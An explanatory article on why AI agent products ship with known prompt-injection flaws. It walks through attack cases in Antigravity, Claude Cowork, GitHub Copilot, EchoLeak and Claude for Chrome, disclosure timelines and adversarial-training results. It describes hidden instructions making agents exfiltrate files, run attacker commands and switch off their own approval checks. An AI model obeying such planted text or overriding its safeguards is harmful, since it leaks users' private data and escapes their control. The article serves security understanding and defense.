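# Why AI Products Ship With Known Security Flaws

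## Prompt injection, AI agents and what it means for a defense to lag

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to read a user's email, open files, browse the web or run commands on a computer. Attackers can hijack an agent by leaving text where it will read it, and researchers have publicly described such attacks since 2022. Companies keep releasing vulnerable agents. Some have shipped a product, or kept selling it, after a researcher reported the exact flaw. They do so partly for technical reasons, and partly because of who bears the harm when an agent is hijacked and who can see the risk beforehand.

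### How an agent works

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer and co-creator of the Django web framework, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool here is an ordinary piece of software, such as a mail reader. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program around the model runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. This loop repeats until the task is done.

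An agent's reach depends on what its user connects to it. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, as most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, including inbox, calendar, programs and chat apps. Much of this access now uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (November 2024) explains that a developer can expose a data source through an MCP "server", which any AI application that acts as an MCP "client" can use. A year later, the project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), counted 10,000 active servers and reported support in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. A user can therefore assemble an agent from parts that no single company tested together.

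The weakness comes from how a language model takes in text. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The vendor's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all sit in that sequence. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Vendors can train a model to give some text priority over other text, but the model will sometimes fail to do so.

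Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or a file, rather than in what the user types. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, whereas indirect injection harms a user who did nothing wrong. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre released jointly with the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and four other government agencies, treats prompt injection as a risk that every agent inherits from its underlying language model.

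### One email, one file, one web request

Suppose Ana asks her AI assistant to summarize the morning's email. The assistant can read her mail, open files in her cloud drive and fetch web pages. One message, from a stranger, has a few ordinary lines about a meeting, followed by an instruction for the assistant to find the guest list for Ana's birthday party and send it to a web address the stranger controls.

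The program around the model builds the input by joining the vendor's standing instructions, Ana's request and the text of each message end to end, so the stranger's sentence is now text like the rest. The model may well ignore it. If it doesn't, it writes a request to the file tool, the program runs the request, and the guest list is added to the model's input. The model then writes a request to the web tool that includes the guest list. Fetching a page sends data to the server as well as retrieving it, so whoever runs the server can see the list. Ana gets her summary and doesn't notice any of this.

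Untrusted data, in this case an email, reached a tool with access to private files, and a web request then carried a file out, which security people call data exfiltration. The mail reader, the file tool and the web tool all worked as their developers intended, so the vendor has no obvious faulty line of code to correct.

An agent may ignore a malicious email one day and obey the same email the next, so testers measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran five malicious tasks against an agent built on a 2024 Claude model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one try each, and 80% with 25 tries. The exact rates are out of date, but the increase with repeated tries is still relevant because Ana's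 stranger can send 25 emails.

### How the attack class became public

The earliest dated report of prompt injection was made privately, four months before the attack had a name. Preamble, an AI security company, emailed OpenAI examples of the attack on GPT-3 on May 3, 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble made the exchange public on September 22. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) gives the same sequence and credits Jon Cefalu with the report.

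Willison (2022) named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on September 12, 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. The name is modeled on SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text typed into a form ends up running as a database command. Web developers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models. On September 15, three days after the attack was named, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot built on GPT-3, and strangers hijacked it at once. The next day, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison reported having "no idea how to reliably beat" the attack. An April 2023 note on the original post describes separating the inputs as extremely difficult, if not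 impossible, with the models of the time.

Those early hijackings were mostly jokes because the bot could only talk. In *Not what you've signed up for*, first released in February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker never touches the victim's system. They built a mock assistant that could search, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes, a combination no commercial product yet offered. A planted email made the assistant forward the malicious text to the user's contacts, so the injection spread like a worm. They also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat through text hidden in a web page. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but the same kind of prompt was not blocked when it arrived in a page.

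Greshake and colleagues tested the email attacks with prepared content and fake tools, and found that their attack on a code-completion product was much less effective inside larger programs. The paper therefore shows that the attacks were possible, but gives little idea of how often they would work. Still, it names personal assistants that read mail, access private data and send messages as a target. Ana's case is very similar, and anyone designing an email agent after February 2023 could have read about this kind of attack.

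*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) gives a test for the data-theft version that a non-specialist can apply. An agent is vulnerable if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Ana's assistant has all three, through her drive, the stranger's email and the web tool. Removing any one of them would prevent this particular theft. Willison points out that MCP makes the combination easy to create by accident because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources.

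The test has limits, since an agent that can't send data out can still delete a mailbox if an email contains an instruction to do so. Meta turned the idea into a "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have at most two of the properties in any session unless a person must approve its actions before they happen. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the web-security project OWASP, called both ideas helpful heuristics but incomplete defenses, noting that some attacks work with only two of the properties present. Fogel's overall verdict was that prompt injection remains unsolved (Poireault, 2026).

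### Known class, known flaw

An attack class is a family of attacks that share one cause, while a flaw is a single weakness in one product. For Ana's assistant, the class is "models act on instructions in the content they read", which has been publicly known for years. The flaw is that this assistant's web tool will contact a stranger's server while a private file is in the model's input, and nobody knows about it until somebody tests the assistant.

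The two call for different remedies. A fix removes a flaw, while a mitigation only makes its exploitation rarer or less harmful. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation*, guidance from a US center that coordinates vulnerability reports, advises vendors to treat mitigation as a stopgap until a fix is ready. Vendors of AI products can often fix the individual flaw. Willison listed 14 cases of this kind of data theft between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others, and added that vendors had closed almost all such holes promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data got out. These repairs did not eliminate the class of flaw, because a model that can't reliably identify the source of its instructions will still be open to attack by another route.

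When a vendor is said to have shipped an AI agent "with a known flaw", it may have had a report about that product and released it anyway, or it may only have known that agents in general can be hijacked. The first is the more serious charge. But knowing about the general weakness matters more here than it would for most software, because a vendor that understands prompt injection can be fairly sure its own agent is vulnerable, even if it doesn't know which attack would work.

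### Which lag?

The lag between an attack and its defense is the time between two dates, and there are at least six to choose from: when someone published the class of attack, when a researcher reported the flaw to the vendor, when the vendor acknowledged it, when the product shipped, when a mitigation went live, and when the vendor told users. These events don't always happen in that order.

In an invented example, a vendor ships an email assistant in March 2025. The class of flaw involved has been public since February 2023, the only real date in the example. In June 2025, a researcher reports a flaw like the one in Ana's case. The vendor acknowledges it in July, deploys a mitigation in October and tells users in January 2026.

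| From | To | Lag | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class published | Mitigation deployed | 32 months | How long the public knowledge went unused |
| Class published | Product shipped | 25 months | How much warning the vendor had before release |
| Product shipped | Mitigation deployed | 7 months | How long users ran the unmitigated product |
| Flaw reported | Mitigation deployed | 4 months | How fast the vendor responded |
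| Flaw acknowledged | Mitigation deployed | 3 months | How long the work took once the vendor accepted the report |
| Mitigation deployed | Users told | 3 months | How long users stayed in the dark afterwards |

A critic and a vendor can both be right about the same product when the critic says the defense lagged by almost three years and the vendor says three months, because they measure the lag differently.

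The most useful interval for judging a vendor is the exposure window, the time when a product is in use and the vendor knows about a flaw that attackers can still exploit. In the example, the window opens in June 2025, when the vendor receives the report. If the researcher had reported the flaw during a private test in January, the window would have opened on release day in March. Its closing date depends on what the October change did. If the change removed the only way to exploit the flaw, the window lasted four months. If it only reduced the attack success rate, for example from 40% to 5%, the window is still open, even if the vendor calls the change a fix.

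Real cases seldom have all six dates on record, even for conventional software. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected open, machine-readable records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. Of these, 98% had a public disclosure date, 15.7% had a dated fix, and none had a date for when the vendor received or acknowledged a report. Nobody can work out from these records how quickly any vendor acted once it knew about a vulnerability.

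Conventional software also ships with known flaws, and some of its fixes come late. In *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the fix came before public disclosure for about 86% of the vulnerabilities studied, after it for 6%, and never for 2%. Whole classes of flaws have lasted much longer. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and according to David C, it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare. Web developers had a fix for it but were slow to adopt it. Agent vendors have no equivalent fix for prompt injection as a whole, so they must ship with some of the risk, remove features that customers want, or wait. That doesn't explain why they so often choose to ship, or why some ship even with flaws they could have fixed.

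## Known flaws that reached shipped products

### From Windsurf to Google Antigravity

In May 2025, Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported several flaws to Windsurf, which made a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Google then paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive license to Windsurf's code. In November, Google released its own editor, Antigravity, based on that code, and Rehberger found that the flaws were still there. His post *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published the week after the release, describes five security issues.

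A coding agent has more power than Ana's email assistant. It reads a developer's files, which often include passwords for other services, and runs commands on the developer's computer. Two of Rehberger's five issues, both carried over from Windsurf, exposed those passwords. In one, text planted in a source file made the agent read the password file and send its contents to an outside server using its web-fetching tool. In the other, the agent leaked the passwords in the web address of an image it displayed.

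Antigravity also let its agent use tools connected through MCP without human approval. Rehberger planted instructions in a ticket on a project-tracking service. When a developer asked the agent to open the ticket, the agent ran his commands on the developer's machine. The instructions could be invisible, because Gemini, Google's model, follows instructions written in certain characters that editors don't display. Rehberger had first reported that weakness when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024, so Google had known about it for at least 21 months.

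The remaining issue was a default setting in Antigravity that let the model decide whether a terminal command was safe enough to run without asking the developer. This gave some protection, since both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse commands that looked malicious, and Rehberger needed "a few tricks" to get around the refusals. But the editor itself enforced nothing, so an attacker only had to get the model to run a command.

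The security firm PromptArmor found another route at about the same time. Its *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack in which a developer gives the agent a link to an integration guide that contains instructions in tiny type. The default settings barred the agent from opening the password file, but Gemini got the contents through the terminal and sent them out through Antigravity's browser tool. That tool could only visit approved sites, but Google's default list included a public service where anyone can set up a page and log the requests it receives. The attack required the browser tool to be switched on, but PromptArmor also found three ways to get data out without it.

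Google's answers were inconsistent. Willison (2025) writes in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that another researcher had reported the image route soon after the release, and Google labeled it "intended behavior". Google then published a page of known issues, which made reports of them ineligible for rewards. The page listed two issues, data exfiltration and code execution, both through prompt injection. Google added that it was working on fixes. PromptArmor decided not to report its own attack privately before publishing it, saying Google had already indicated that it knew about this kind of risk.

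Google knew about the invisible instructions flaw when it released Antigravity, because that report had gone to Google itself, so the exposure window for that flaw was open from the first day. It is less clear whether Google knew about the other flaws. Rehberger had sent the May reports to Windsurf, and licensing Windsurf's code did not necessarily give Google access to them. Rehberger guesses that the release caught Google's security team off guard. But Rehberger had also published four posts about Windsurf in August, covering leaked secrets, invisible instructions and missing controls on MCP tools. Anyone at Google who looked up the security record of the $2.4 billion purchase would have found them. Antigravity also showed new users a warning about data exfiltration, so somebody at Google had thought about the general problem before the release.

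Google handled a later Antigravity bug much more conventionally. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how researchers at Pillar Security, another security firm, used the agent's file-search tool to run an attacker's code. The tool passed text from the model to a second program without checking it. The attack worked even in Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, because the agent ran the search tool before any of Secure Mode's restrictions applied.

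Pillar reported the bug on January 7, 2026, according to its own timeline (CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* gives January 6). Google accepted the report on January 24, marked the bug as fixed on February 28, 52 days after Pillar reported it, and later paid a bounty.

The search bug was a conventional programming error of a kind programmers have known how to fix for decades. Most of the November issues came from decisions about what the agent may do without asking. Rehberger still considers them "relatively simple bug fixes", and in a narrow sense he is right, since Google could have made the editor ask before every MCP action. But that would have made one of Antigravity's main features, a screen for managing several agents that work in the background, less useful, because the agents would keep stopping to ask permission.

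### Claude's file-upload route

In the Antigravity case, one company received the reports and another shipped the product. Anthropic doesn't have that excuse for a flaw in Claude that Rehberger reported in October 2025, because it both received the report and ships Claude.

Anthropic had recently allowed Claude to make network requests from its sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs code. By default, Claude could reach only a short list of approved addresses, mostly sites that distribute software packages. The first address on the list was Anthropic's own API, the interface through which other programs use Claude. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that this was a problem because anyone with an Anthropic account can upload files there.

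In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asks Claude to summarize a document from an attacker. Instructions in the document make Claude save part of the user's chat history to a file and upload it to Anthropic. The upload uses the attacker's account key instead of the user's, so the file goes to the attacker's account. The network filter allows the upload because Anthropic's address is approved. Claude refused many versions of the attack, and Rehberger took some time to find one that worked reliably.

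Rehberger reported this on October 25 through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it considered the flaw a model safety issue. Rehberger objected that it was a security vulnerability in the default network settings, and published the attack without the exact text. On October 30 Anthropic confirmed that data exfiltration flaws like this one were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake in its process.

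The post also proposed fixing the flaw by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Claude could still have done everything its users wanted from the API.

On January 12, 2026, 79 days after the report, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office workers who don't write code. A user gives Cowork a folder on their computer and asks it to sort, edit or analyze the contents. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same upload route worked in Cowork. In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of real estate files and adds a document found online that contains invisible instructions. Cowork then uploads a loan estimate, with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's account without needing anyone's approval. PromptArmor ran this attack on Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, but a variant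 also worked on Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting injections.

Rehberger's post describes the original flaw in the code-running feature of the ordinary Claude chatbot. PromptArmor traces the Cowork flaw to that same environment for running code, so Anthropic carried the flaw into Cowork along with the component. Some press accounts, including Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*, instead place the original flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

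Anthropic had told users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison had already objected that it is unfair to ask this of people who aren't programmers, and PromptArmor quoted him. His objection is hard to disagree with, because the instructions in PromptArmor's document were white text on a white background, and a user who opened the command log would have seen a request to Anthropic.

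By January 16, Anthropic had confirmed that it planned to update Cowork's virtual machine, the isolated software-based computer where its code runs, and to change how the machine interacts with the API (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*).

Anthropic described the repair in an account of how it contains its agents, which Willison (2026) linked to on May 30. According to InfoQ's summary, *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), a checkpoint inside the virtual machine now accepts only the credential issued for that session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Rehberger had suggested a very similar fix seven months earlier. The account gives no date for the change, so the exposure window is known only to have lasted at least 83 days, from the report to the promise of an update,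 and at most 217.

Of the cases here, this one best supports the more serious charge against vendors, because Anthropic received a report, agreed that it was valid, and then released a new product with the same flaw. In mitigation, Anthropic called Cowork a research preview, limited the first release to paying subscribers on its Max plan and published warnings. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* adds that Anthropic boasted of building Cowork in about a week and a half. A team working at that speed would naturally reuse the existing sandbox and may not have known about an open report against it, so Cowork could have shipped with the flaw without anyone deciding to accept the risk. But the company as a whole knew about the flaw and had 79 days to act.

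### The Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger's Windsurf posts were part of the Month of AI Bugs, an almost daily series on flaws in AI agents that ran in August 2025. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 entries, 27 of which concern 15 named products, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q Developer. Windsurf has four entries, more than any other product. Of the other two entries, one covers "deep research" agents in general and one demonstrates a virus that spreads between coding agents.

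The home page of Rehberger's project, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), states that vendors had fixed "many" of the flaws, and that the project also aimed to expose vendors who didn't respond. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first 15 posts and found "an alarming number of cases" in which the vendor had a report for 90 or 120 days and did not fix the problem. These descriptions can both be true, but neither source gives the number of flaws that vendors had fixed by the time Rehberger published.

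The wrap-up lists titles without the dates of reports or fixes, so it supports only a minimum count of fixed flaws. At least five of the 29 entries were fixed. Three were in Amp, a coding agent, and had fixes announced in the post titles. The other two were in GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. At least one entry stayed open well after August. Google's coding agent Jules obeyed invisible instructions because it runs on Gemini, and in November Rehberger wrote that Google still had not addressed this in the model or its API. The list doesn't show whether the other 23 were fixed, and six entries are too few for a meaningful percentage.

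The posts describe several companies making the same mistake, which is approving web addresses that an attacker can use to collect data. On August 1, Rehberger showed that ChatGPT would load images from a range of Microsoft addresses that OpenAI had approved, although anyone can rent storage in that range and log the requests. The next day, he showed that the suggested list of approved sites for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, included addresses where anyone can rent a server. In October, he found that Claude could send files to an approved address where anyone can open an account. In November, PromptArmor found the logging service on Antigravity's default list.

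In each of these cases, a vendor approved a destination because it trusted the company that ran it, and overlooked that the company's other customers could receive data there. The cases involved three vendors in less than four months, and the first two were public before the others came to light. An engineer who had read the August posts could have checked whether a stranger could collect data at each approved site, which did not require a better language model.

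Willison suggests that most of the flaws vendors left open were ones they couldn't close without making the tool much less useful, and that some of these systems are "simply insecure as designed." This explanation fits Devin, an autonomous programming agent that often runs unattended. Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin and found no protection against injected commands. The explanation also fits Jules, which had unrestricted access to the internet. Developers want such agents to install software, read documentation and test what they build, and an attacker can use the same abilities.

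The explanation works less well for the Claude upload route. Hardly any legitimate user needs Claude to upload files to someone else's Anthropic account, so blocking this takes almost nothing away from users. Anthropic's engineers did have to spend time building the checkpoint, but that is a different burden from making the product worse. Vendors evidently leave some flaws open even when users would barely notice the fix.

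### Flaws that vendors closed before publication

Microsoft's repair of a flaw in GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, went roughly as it should. Copilot normally asked for human approval before running commands, but it could edit project files without asking, including the one that held its own settings. Malicious text in the project could therefore make Copilot switch off the approval step and then run any command. Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft released a patch 44 days later, on August 12, and Rehberger published the same day. The flaw's CVE number, CVE-2025-53773, is a public identifier that security teams use to check whether they are affected.

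Claude Code had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-55284. The tool also asked for approval before running commands, except for a small set that Anthropic considered harmless. That set included a few network diagnostic tools that look up a website's address. A lookup sends the website's name to a server, and a hijacked agent can put stolen data in the name. Anthropic, which took months over the upload route, fixed this flaw in version 1.0.4, before Rehberger described it publicly on August 11.

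The best-known case from 2025 is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an attacker could steal internal data by sending a single email, which the victim didn't have to open or click. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents, and the data then leaked through an image's web address. The attack is almost the same as in Ana's case, but in a product used by large companies. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

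People often cite EchoLeak as a success, and it was one, but Microsoft took around four months to fix the flaw, longer than the 79 days between Rehberger's report on Claude and the launch of Cowork. Copilot was on sale and exposed the whole time. Customers were protected mostly because attackers had no public description of the flaw until after the repair. A description of the Claude flaw had been online since October when Anthropic launched Cowork, which exposed a new set of users to it.

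Each of the three repairs blocked one route but left the same class of attack possible. One made a settings file harder to change, another shortened a list of exempt commands, and the third stopped Copilot from sending data out in one particular way.

### The attacks of July 2026

Almost a year after the Month of AI Bugs, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped four pieces of research published within about ten days in July and argued that they exposed one shared weakness. The group is weaker evidence than it looks that vendors still ship known flaws, because only one item, about Anthropic's browser extension Claude for Chrome, was a flaw that researchers had reported to a vendor and then found still in the product. The other three were a paper on corrupting an agent's memory, research involving a tampered model with downloadable weights, and a survey of the connectors that link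 agents to other services.

Claude for Chrome can read a user's Gmail, calendar and Google Docs. In late April 2026, the security firm LayerX showed that other browser extensions could send it commands, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. Claude for Chrome accepted any request that came from the claude.ai website without checking which program had made it. LayerX found Anthropic's first mitigation incomplete. In May, Anthropic limited outside requests to nine preset tasks, so that other extensions could no longer give Claude arbitrary commands.

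However, three of the nine tasks read the user's mail, documents and calendar. On May 21 another firm, Manifold Security, reported that another extension could still start these tasks by faking a mouse click, because Claude for Chrome didn't check whether clicks came from a person. Manifold also reported that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could turn off permission checks. Attackers could not directly exploit this second flaw remotely, but it could make some future flaw much worse.

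According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic acknowledged both reports the following day and then closed them. It closed the first because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix." It closed the second because, it said, only the extension used the setting, for tasks that users had already agreed to run unattended. By June 9 Anthropic had marked its internal ClaudeBleed report as resolved. But on July 7 Manifold examined the current version, eight releases after the one it had reported on in May, and found the relevant code unchanged. The Hacker News unpacked that version itself and confirmed both weaknesses. As of July 14 there was no patch, CVE number or advisory from Anthropic.

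The danger to most users was limited. An attacker first had to get an extension with permission to run on claude.ai onto the victim's browser. In the default mode, the victim also had to click an approval box before Claude read anything. Only users who had turned on "Act without asking" would have lost data silently. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

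The report was 54 days old on July 14, which isn't damning by itself either, since Google took 52 days over the file-search bug in Antigravity. The closed reports are more worrying. The researchers say a one-line check would reject fake clicks, so neither technical difficulty nor lost usefulness is a good explanation for leaving the flaw in place. Anthropic may have judged that the remaining risk didn't justify a change, or it may have overlooked the problem when it closed one report as a duplicate of the other. Users were exposed in either case, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

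Other research from the summer shows that this kind of attack still works across the industry. LayerX got six AI browsers and browser assistants, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Claude for Chrome, to hand over a user's passwords by presenting the task as part of a game. Most were still vulnerable when The Next Web published *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*. In August, Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on five browser agents at the Black Hat security conference, using ordinary content such as emails and calendar invitations. Zenity had first shown the technique on Comet in March, according to Notebookcheck, and Comet was among the five. These results show how little protection browser agents have, but they are weaker evidence that any one vendor ignored a report, since the March demonstration on Comet was only a general warning to the makers of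 the other four.

### Dates and outcomes

The table puts the cases in order of the first report to a vendor.

| Flaw | Reported | Made public | What the vendor did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | June 2025 | Fixed it in May 2025, after about four months |
| Windsurf flaws, later in Google Antigravity | May 2025, to Windsurf | August 2025 for Windsurf, November 2025 for Antigravity | Google released Antigravity with them, then listed known issues and promised fixes |
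| Network lookups, Claude Code | Before August 2025 | August 11, 2025 | Fixed it before publication |
| Settings file, GitHub Copilot | June 29, 2025 | August 12, 2025 | Fixed it on August 12, after 44 days |
| File upload, Claude and Cowork | October 25, 2025 | October 2025 | Closed the report, reversed that after five days, launched Cowork with the flaw on January 12, 2026, and described a fix by May 30 |
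| File search, Google Antigravity | January 7, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | Fixed it on February 28, after 52 days |
| Fake clicks, Claude for Chrome | May 21, 2026 | July 2026 | Closed the report, with no patch by July 14 |

Publicized cases are a biased sample, so these seven can't support an estimate of how often vendors ship known flaws. A researcher whose report gets a quick fix has less reason to write an angry post about it, and journalists have less reason to cover it. PromptArmor, Pillar, Manifold and most of the other firms involved also sell AI security, so they profit when customers worry. This affects which findings they promote and how alarming the headlines are, but it doesn't make the findings wrong. The Hacker News checked Manifold's independently, and Anthropic later confirmed the upload route. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because flaws that vendors find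 internally and decide not to fix rarely become public. These cases are researchers' demonstrations, so they can't show how often criminals used the same routes.

Comparing cases within one company avoids some of this trouble. Anthropic fixed the lookup flaw in Claude Code before anyone published it, but launched Cowork with a flaw it had already acknowledged. Google fixed the file-search bug in under two months and left Gemini open to invisible instructions for nearly two years. A company that simply didn't care about security, or didn't know how to do it, would not have fixed some flaws and left others open.

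## What can be fixed and what a fix costs

Part of the lag exists because nobody knows how to completely remove one kind of flaw, the model's susceptibility to injected text. A second kind comes from design choices in the software around the model, such as loading images from any web address, running commands without approval or allowing connections to too many servers. Vendors can fix these flaws because that software is conventional and follows fixed rules.

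Most of the attacks on shipped products needed both a model that obeyed a stranger's instructions and a route for the data to leave. In EchoLeak, Microsoft had no sure way to stop Copilot from obeying a stranger's email, but it could block that route, and eventually did. The attack through Cowork's file uploads and most of the Antigravity flaws had the same two parts. So a vendor that can't make its model reliable can often still stop a particular data theft.

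### Training, filters and attackers who adapt

Vendors mainly use adversarial training to make the model itself harder to fool. They collect injections that work on the model, then train it to carry on with the user's task despite them. If Ana's assistant refused whenever an email looked suspicious, any stranger could stop her from getting a summary, so it has to ignore the malicious sentence and still use the rest of the message.

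Vendors can also add an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Both methods use training on past attacks and work well against similar ones. But an adaptive attacker studies the defense and keeps rewriting the injection until it gets through.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against injections or jailbreaks, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defense with an automated loop that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defenses by hand.

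The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses. One defense, called prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Fixed attacks had beaten it and a similar method as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of the four classifiers more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively broke every scenario.

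Classifiers failed partly because many successful injections looked like routine office instructions. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of genuine email.

Unlike Ana's stranger, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking a classifier, could see how confident it was. But the stranger could subscribe to the same assistant and practice on it before writing to Ana. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of defense, since they stop careless attackers. Their results are mainly a reason to distrust the near-zero scores, which came from attackers who weren't trying very hard.

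The same thing has since happened with newer models and a commercial product. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attack-writing tool that succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model on which every fixed attack had failed. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode, a setting in Claude Code that replaces human approval with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Rehberger then built a targeted attack in which content from a website led Claude Code to run an attacker's code. It worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. The firm's 720 failed attacks are good evidence about the 72 scenarios it tested, which did not include Rehberger's.

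### When more training attacks don't help

Training a model on a larger collection of attacks can leave it more vulnerable to unfamiliar ones than training it on a smaller collection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) used PISmith and another attack tool, RL-Hammer, on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection 47.5% of the time and the other copy 27.5% of the time.

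The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four combinations of model and training method tested. But Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the test had only 40 tasks, so the headline gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other three combinations the gap was one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The study also compares trained agents only with each other, so it doesn't show that training made an agent easier to hijack than no training.

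The likely explanation is repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it keeps rewording it, so the model trains thousands of times on the same few tricks. To test this, He and colleagues built a tool that earned extra reward for successful attacks of a new type. Its collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest, at 8,299 injections, and training on its attacks gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four combinations. A large collection is therefore fine if the attacks are varied, and a vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks means little without some measure of how different they were.

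The team's full method also changed how the model learns from the attacks. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, it cut the success rate of an attacker with about 250 tries per task from 92.5% to 10%. That is a large improvement, but the attacker was a small model with no instructions tailored to the defense. This was a fairly weak test by the standard of Nasr and colleagues, and a determined human would probably succeed more often.

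### Current attack success rates

Companies publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from the company's own automated attacker and from Gray Swan, an outside testing firm. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers the previous generation. VentureBeat reports figures from the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) reports figures from the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

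| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% with one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's automated attacker | 3.77% per attempt |
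| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.21% per attempt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
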